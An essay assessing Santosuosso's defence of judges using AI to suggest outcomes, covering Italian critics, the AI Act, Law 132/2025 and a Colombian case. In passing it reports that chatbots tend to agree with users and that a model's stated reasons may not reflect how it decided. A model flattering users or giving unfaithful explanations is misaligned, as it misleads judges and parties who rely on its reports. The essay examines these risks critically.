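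### Could a judge rationalise whatever the machine suggests?

If this judge's court had sent in only its bitterly contested cases, the system would suggest €530 instead. The judge could defend that figure too, because the same calculation gives about €530 if the child costs €930 a month instead of €800, and with incomplete receipts either estimate might be reasonable. But to defend €1,500, the judge would have to find that the child costs about €2,500 a month in a family that earns €3,600, and an appeal court would notice that this is implausible.

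Having to justify the result in law therefore stops gross errors, but not errors within the judge's discretion. It stops the fewest errors where discretion is widest, as in Santosuosso's own examples of decisions that are not strictly rule-based, such as those on a child's best interest. The requirement can also miss human bias. *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions* (Liu and Li, 2019) found in experiments with Chinese judges that judges may use a range of legal techniques to justify a biased decision.

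Santosuosso would reply by demanding a fair comparison, since judges can rationalise their own prejudices just as easily. The studies support him, but a prejudiced judge affects the cases in one courtroom, while a system can repeat the same error in every court that uses it, including the court that hears the appeal. He does not make the better reply, that software is easier to test. Auditors can test it on thousands of invented families, changing one detail at a time, which would be impractical with a judge. This is a good answer if the courts commission the audits.

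### Do reasons still act as a check?

Writing reasons informs the parties, but it should also make judges think harder. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, describe the expectation that judges will stay closer to the law if they have to write out their reasons and know that others will read them. Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, tested this by giving serving Chinese judges material meant to turn them against a defendant. Judges who had to write their reasons before deciding were significantly less affected than those who decided straight away. A compulsory period of deliberation had a similar effect. When judges delegated the writing, the bias grew stronger.

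Santosuosso relies on procedures in which the judge announces the ruling first and writes the reasons later. Those procedures lack the protection that Liu found, because a judge who has read out €530 in court and then struggles to defend it can no longer change the ruling.

Deference makes this problem worse. Coan and Surden (2025) warn that people who use AI systems for legal questions can easily overlook the choices built into them, because the analysis seems neutral and objective. If a language model also drafts the reasons, the judge has delegated the writing, much as American judges do with their clerks. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes a test based on the qualifying exam for a Polish appeal tribunal, in which judges said one model's work "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Current models are much better and make fewer mistakes, but this also makes people less inclined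 to read their work carefully. A model's explanation may also not reflect how it reached its decision. In an April 2026 lecture reported by the University of Chicago Law School, Eric Posner said "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations for their actual decisions".

One system could then supply the €450 and another the calculation that begins with €800, and the judge would only sign. Calamandrei's apologia was at least the judge's defence of their own decision. Santosuosso wrote before language models could do this convincingly. He requires judges to make the result their own, which rules out merely signing, but nobody can tell from the finished judgment whether the judge has done so.

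Liu's results suggest a remedy that Santosuosso does not propose. The judge could write down a provisional sum and the reasons for it before seeing the system's figure, and then explain any change. The judge would still get a second opinion, but would lose much of the time the software was supposed to save.

### Can a party contest an influence that nobody discloses?

Judges already use AI without the parties knowing. Althouse (2026), a law blogger, quotes a *Washington Post* report that over 60 percent of surveyed judges had used it in their work, and points out that this counts only those who admitted it. In February 2026 a US appeals court reviewed a decision by a judge who had told a newspaper about using AI in a case on Texas election law. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026), the court wrote, "Whether it was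 this case is uncertain".

Santosuosso can reply that parties have never had access to everything that shapes a decision, since panel deliberations are secret. He can also point out that a party can attack the stated grounds without knowing where the idea came from. For example, a parent who thinks €800 is too high can produce the receipts to dispute it.

That works less well for the €530. The parent can dispute the estimate of €930, but has no reason to ask how the judgments got into the database, which is where the error lies. When an Italian civil court appoints an expert, by contrast, the parties can appoint their own experts and comment on the report. To give them a similar chance here, the judge would only need to tell them that the court consulted a system, what sum it suggested and which judgments it was trained on, without explaining the neural network.

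Santosuosso does not rule out a judge relying on an opaque system. He lists transparency and the right of both sides to be heard among the concerns that courts share with public administration, but he does not make disclosure a condition of using the system.

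## How did Italian jurists respond, and what have law and courts done since?

Italian jurists published little about the book itself. It seems never to have had a full-length review, and the best-documented response is the University of Pisa's online seminar of 10 June 2020. The wider Italian debate on AI in court has been much livelier, and Santosuosso has continued to take part in it.

### The Pisa seminar

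Detect, Pisa's research centre on law and frontier technologies, hosted the event, and its director, Dianora Poletti, was due to chair it. The programme listed Santosuosso alongside Francesco Marcelloni, a computing professor, and Elettra Stradella, a public lawyer. Four other speakers had shorter slots, and the public could ask questions. In its notice, Università di Pisa presented the book as a starting point for examining how AI affects the people who interpret and apply the law, including academics, lawyers, notaries and judges. The university promised to cover "opportunities and risks", which is more cautious than the book's subtitle. The notice shows that there was interest in the book, but not that anyone agreed with it.

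### Battiston's alarm and Casonato's question

The *BioLaw Journal* printed Santosuosso's 2020 essay immediately before one by Roberto Battiston, an experimental physicist at the University of Trento. Battiston raises the kind of alarm that Santosuosso dismisses, though he was not replying to the book. He argues that commercial and military competition is pushing AI past human abilities in one field after another, while legal and ethical thinking lags behind. He cites five principles that two British research councils introduced in 2011, including that people, not robots, are the responsible agents, and that it must always be possible to tell a robot from a human. He thinks military drones, mass face recognition and telephone assistants that imitate people already violate these principles. He compares humanity to a skilled woodcutter sawing through the branch he sits on, and calls for drastic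 choices and worldwide legislation.

Santosuosso and Battiston both want the law to keep people in charge. Santosuosso expects rules to develop along with the machines, while Battiston fears they will come too late unless lawmakers act at once. None of Battiston's examples comes from a court, so his warning does not affect the book's argument about judges.

Casonato's *Intelligenza artificiale e giustizia*, an article on comparative constitutional law from the same year, is more relevant to that argument. Casonato argues that what people think of AI in court depends on what they think a judge is. People who expect judges to find the exact answer will mainly want to know how accurate the machine is, while those who think judges help to make law, if only modestly, will ask whether a machine should have any part in that. The task matters too, because reading a disability score off a table is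 very different from extending a right or deciding whether a defendant is dangerous.

Like Santosuosso, Casonato takes the second view of judges. He concludes that AI may support judges but not replace them. He also describes the rival position of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. On this view, people decide under the influence of moods and friendships and invent logical reasons afterwards, so AI would choose better because it is "noise free". Kahneman's premise is close to Santosuosso's account of how judges write their reasons, yet it leads to replacing the judge. Santosuosso therefore needs more than the claim that reasons come after decisions to justify keeping a human in charge.

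### Giabardo and the moment of discovery

In *Ancora su “Il giudice e l’algoritmo”* (2023), the procedural lawyer Carlo Vittorio Giabardo responds directly to a later article that Santosuosso wrote with Giovanni Sartor, a legal philosopher at the University of Bologna. That article, *La giustizia predittiva: una visione realistica* (2022), discusses predictive justice, the use of software to forecast the outcome of cases from past ones. Giabardo does not cite the 2020 book.

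Giabardo starts from a 1998 article in which Michele Taruffo, a scholar of civil procedure, asked whether formal logic could represent judicial reasoning. Taruffo was sceptical, because a judge chooses among competing hypotheses about facts and law and has to justify the choice. He liked the idea of software that would make criminal sentences more uniform, but warned that it might eliminate the judge's discretion instead of rationalising it.

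Giabardo has similar worries about machine learning. A system trained on thousands of judgments produces the average judge's decision, and he does not accept that relying on it resembles following precedent. A judge who follows a precedent enters a dialogue with a particular earlier judge about particular facts, which is hardly possible with a statistical average. He fears that people will trust judges less than the system, as they trust airline pilots less than the autopilot, and that judges will end up merely ratifying its results, as an examiner does when a scanner marks multiple-choice papers.

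Santosuosso and Sartor had tried to calm this fear. They wrote that machines do not decide anything, because nobody has given them the authority. In their view, machines can take a judge's place only if people give predictions legal force or passively accept them. Giabardo finds this reassuring but considers the risk of passive acceptance high. He asks how many judges will protect themselves by following the software even when the result seems unjust.

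The two sides also differ over discovery, the stage when a judge is still working out what to decide. Giabardo agrees that the written reasons are a rational justification composed afterwards. Santosuosso thinks the law leaves judges free during discovery, so a machine may contribute to it. Giabardo thinks the judge's humanity matters most at this stage, which is where he places empathy, imagination and the ability to listen.

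The US federal judges who treated an unsympathetic defendant more harshly are an awkward example for Giabardo, although he says that emotion helps only if the judge manages it properly.

### Gallone's "reserve of humanity"

Gallone (2024), in *Riserva di umanità, intelligenza artificiale e funzione giurisdizionale alla luce dell'IA Act*, turns the concern for human judges into a legal principle, a "reserve of humanity", meaning a sphere of action that belongs exclusively to people. He finds support for it in several articles of the Italian Constitution. Judges are subject only to the law, so an algorithm's output cannot bind them. A fair trial requires an impartial judge, and he thinks only a person can be impartial. Some scholars even read the right to a "natural judge", which ordinarily prevents anyone from choosing a court after the event, as a right not to face an artificial one.

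Like Santosuosso, Gallone would let software support the judge's decision, but under much stricter conditions. At least at first, he would limit AI to questions of law, and only after the court has established the facts, because the facts of each case are unique. The judge would issue an order putting a legal question to the system. The answer would go into the case file in ordinary language, and the parties could comment on it before the judge decided. The system could, for example, map a court's precedents, including minority ones that another panel has overlooked.

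These conditions would probably exclude the invented maintenance system, since its €450 depends on facts such as the parents' incomes. If a court did consult it, the parents would at least see the figure and could ask where it came from. Santosuosso (2021) does not require this, although the Council of Europe's non-binding ethical charter of 2018 had already said that courts should inform parties of any AI processing of their case and let them object.

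Gallone also warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer uncritically. A judge who learns that 70% of colleagues would decide a case one way may follow them to avoid responsibility. If many judges do this, minority views have less chance of prevailing, and the law stops developing.

### Palmirani and the persuasive machine

In *L'IA nella giustizia*, Palmirani (2026) is more concerned with chatbots that argue than with systems that find patterns in past cases. She worries more that AI will change the conditions in which judges think than that it will replace them. Chatbots tend to agree with their users and can produce more facts and arguments than anyone can check. She cites research on political persuasion in which the most effective systems used over 25 pieces of information in ten minutes of conversation. She adds that people tend to regard ideas they take from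 a chatbot as their own.

This is the most damaging of the Italian criticisms, because Santosuosso relies on judges to make the machine's result their own. If Palmirani is right, a chatbot could lead judges to a result that they sincerely believed they had made their own. Her evidence on persuasion comes from conversations about politics, not from trials. A judge also hears lawyers for both sides, which should give some protection, though less if the lawyers consult the same chatbot.

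Palmirani proposes hybrid AI, which combines statistical models with explicit rules and legal logic. For example, a language model may rely on a provision that Parliament has repealed. A hybrid system could check the model's answer against legal texts in a structured format that records when each provision was in force. She also suggests "devil's advocate" programs that would challenge the judge's first hypothesis.

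This is close to what Santosuosso wanted in 2020, when he praised engineers for combining logic, symbols and neural networks. But Palmirani wants the combination partly so that people can understand and check the results, which she considers essential to the judge's autonomy. Santosuosso sees much of that demand as "explainability anxiety".

### From the 2020 book to *Decidere con l'IA*

Santosuosso's own position also became much more modest than when he called the technology a great opportunity. In the 2022 article, he and Sartor wrote that forecasts of what judges will probably do are of limited use to a judge, whose job is to reach a legally correct decision.

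Santosuosso and Sartor's joint book, *Decidere con l'IA* ("Deciding with AI"; Il Mulino, November 2024), examines public decisions in law. Its subtitle refers to "artificial and natural intelligences", although in 2020 Santosuosso had called this use of "intelligence" a small abuse. According to the book's description, many cognitive functions will no longer belong only to humans, and people will govern the intelligent machines they work with but also be influenced by them. In acknowledging this influence, Santosuosso and Sartor move closer to their critics.

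Other scholars have begun to cite the new book. Longo (2026) cites it in *Intelligenza artificiale generativa e giustizia* on the failure of early attempts to translate open legal standards, such as "public order", into computer code.

The University of Milano-Bicocca's *Presentation of the Book Decidere con l'IA* (2025) announced a discussion with the book's two authors on 19 November 2025. The speakers included Giuseppe Vaciago, who coordinates the Milan Bar's working group on AI, and Francesca Fiecconi, a judge of the Court of Cassation. The main guests at Pisa had been professors, but this panel included people who would have to work with AI in practice, and by then there were new rules to discuss.

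### The AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 allows the use that Santosuosso defends, but classifies it as high-risk. The category covers systems that help a court research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. A system that suggests €450 for a particular child would normally fall within it. The category excludes systems for purely ancillary tasks, such as removing names from judgments. Longo calls the classification a presumption, because a provider can avoid it by showing that its system poses no significant risk.

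Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and allow human oversight. A judge must be able to ignore or reverse the output in any situation. These duties do not require anyone to follow every step of a neural network's calculation, so they fit Santosuosso's view of opaque systems. The duty to control data quality could also help with the biased selection of judgments that raised the suggested maintenance to €530.

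The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a decision that seriously affects them relies on a high-risk system. This right could require more openness than Santosuosso does. But a judge might answer that the decision rests on the written reasons, not the system.

Longo identifies three gaps in the Act. It sets no limits on when a judge may base a decision on a system's output, does not refer to fair-trial guarantees such as the duty to give reasons, and has no explicit rule that human judgment prevails over the machine's assistance. The third criticism is a little harsh, since the preamble states that final decision-making must remain "a human-driven activity". But a preamble guides interpretation and does not impose duties of its own.

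None of these high-risk duties applies yet. When Gallone wrote, they were due to start in August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports an amendment that postpones them, until 2 December 2027 for uses such as those in court.

### Law 132/2025 and the judicial council

Italy adopted its own AI law, Law 132, in September 2025. When courts use AI, Article 15 reserves to the judge all decisions on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing orders. Santosuosso's proposal satisfies this rule because the judge chooses whether to adopt the AI's result and then justifies it. A judge who accepts every suggestion without thinking would formally satisfy it too. Gallone had complained that the 2024 bill affirmed the reserve of humanity without adding anything to it, and the final text has the same weakness.

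Parliament removed an important limit from the bill. The original version allowed AI only for organising and simplifying judicial work and for searching case law and scholarship, which would have ruled out a system that suggests a sum. The final article instead puts the Ministry of Justice in charge of testing and using AI in the courts until Italy has implemented the AI Act, and the postponement will probably prolong this arrangement. A government ministry therefore has a say in which tools independent judges may use. Longo warns that rules in this area affect the separation of powers.

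The Consiglio superiore della magistratura, the governing council of the Italian judiciary, issued its recommendations on 8 October 2025. In the passage on legal research, which Palmirani quotes, the council accepts AI that helps judges build complex searches and sort the results by subject. It sees a high risk if the output becomes the "exclusive or prevalent basis" of the judge's view. It also excludes from the low-risk category any system designed to select the "most relevant" judgments, suggest prevailing interpretations or outline reasons from recurring patterns.

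The recommendations do not forbid the use Santosuosso defends, but that use is harder to reconcile with them than with Law 132. A judge who started from the system's €450 and then looked for reasons might be using the output as the main basis for the decision, even if the reasons were legally sound, while a judge who calculated €450 independently and then checked it against the system would not. The council is concerned with how the judge reached the decision, and Santosuosso thinks judges need not disclose that.

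### In the courts

People who work in the courts have started using chatbots without waiting for these rules. Longo reports that judges, prosecutors, court staff and lawyers now draft documents with them, often without permission. The labour section of the Turin court ruled on 16 September 2025 that lawyers and judges who draft with AI must check the result critically, and warned that they otherwise risk producing manifestly unfounded documents. The ruling is consistent with Santosuosso's insistence that judges take responsibility for a result, but it concerns drafting and not the use of past judgments to suggest an outcome.

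Italian jurists are also writing about systems that predict outcomes. In *AI, diritto e giustizia*, Biasi and Sciacca collect essays on predictive justice, its first applications in criminal proceedings and the risk of replacing people. But Palmirani's survey of AI in the justice system gives no example of an Italian court using such a system to suggest decisions.

Longo's main example of a higher court examining a judge's use of AI comes from Colombia. In a case about a health-related benefit, the judge put four legal questions to ChatGPT and copied the answers into the written reasons. In August 2024 Colombia's Constitutional Court held that judges may use AI as long as it does not replace human judgment, and set twelve conditions, including transparency. The court could examine ChatGPT's role because the judge had disclosed it, a disclosure that Santosuosso's approach would not have required.
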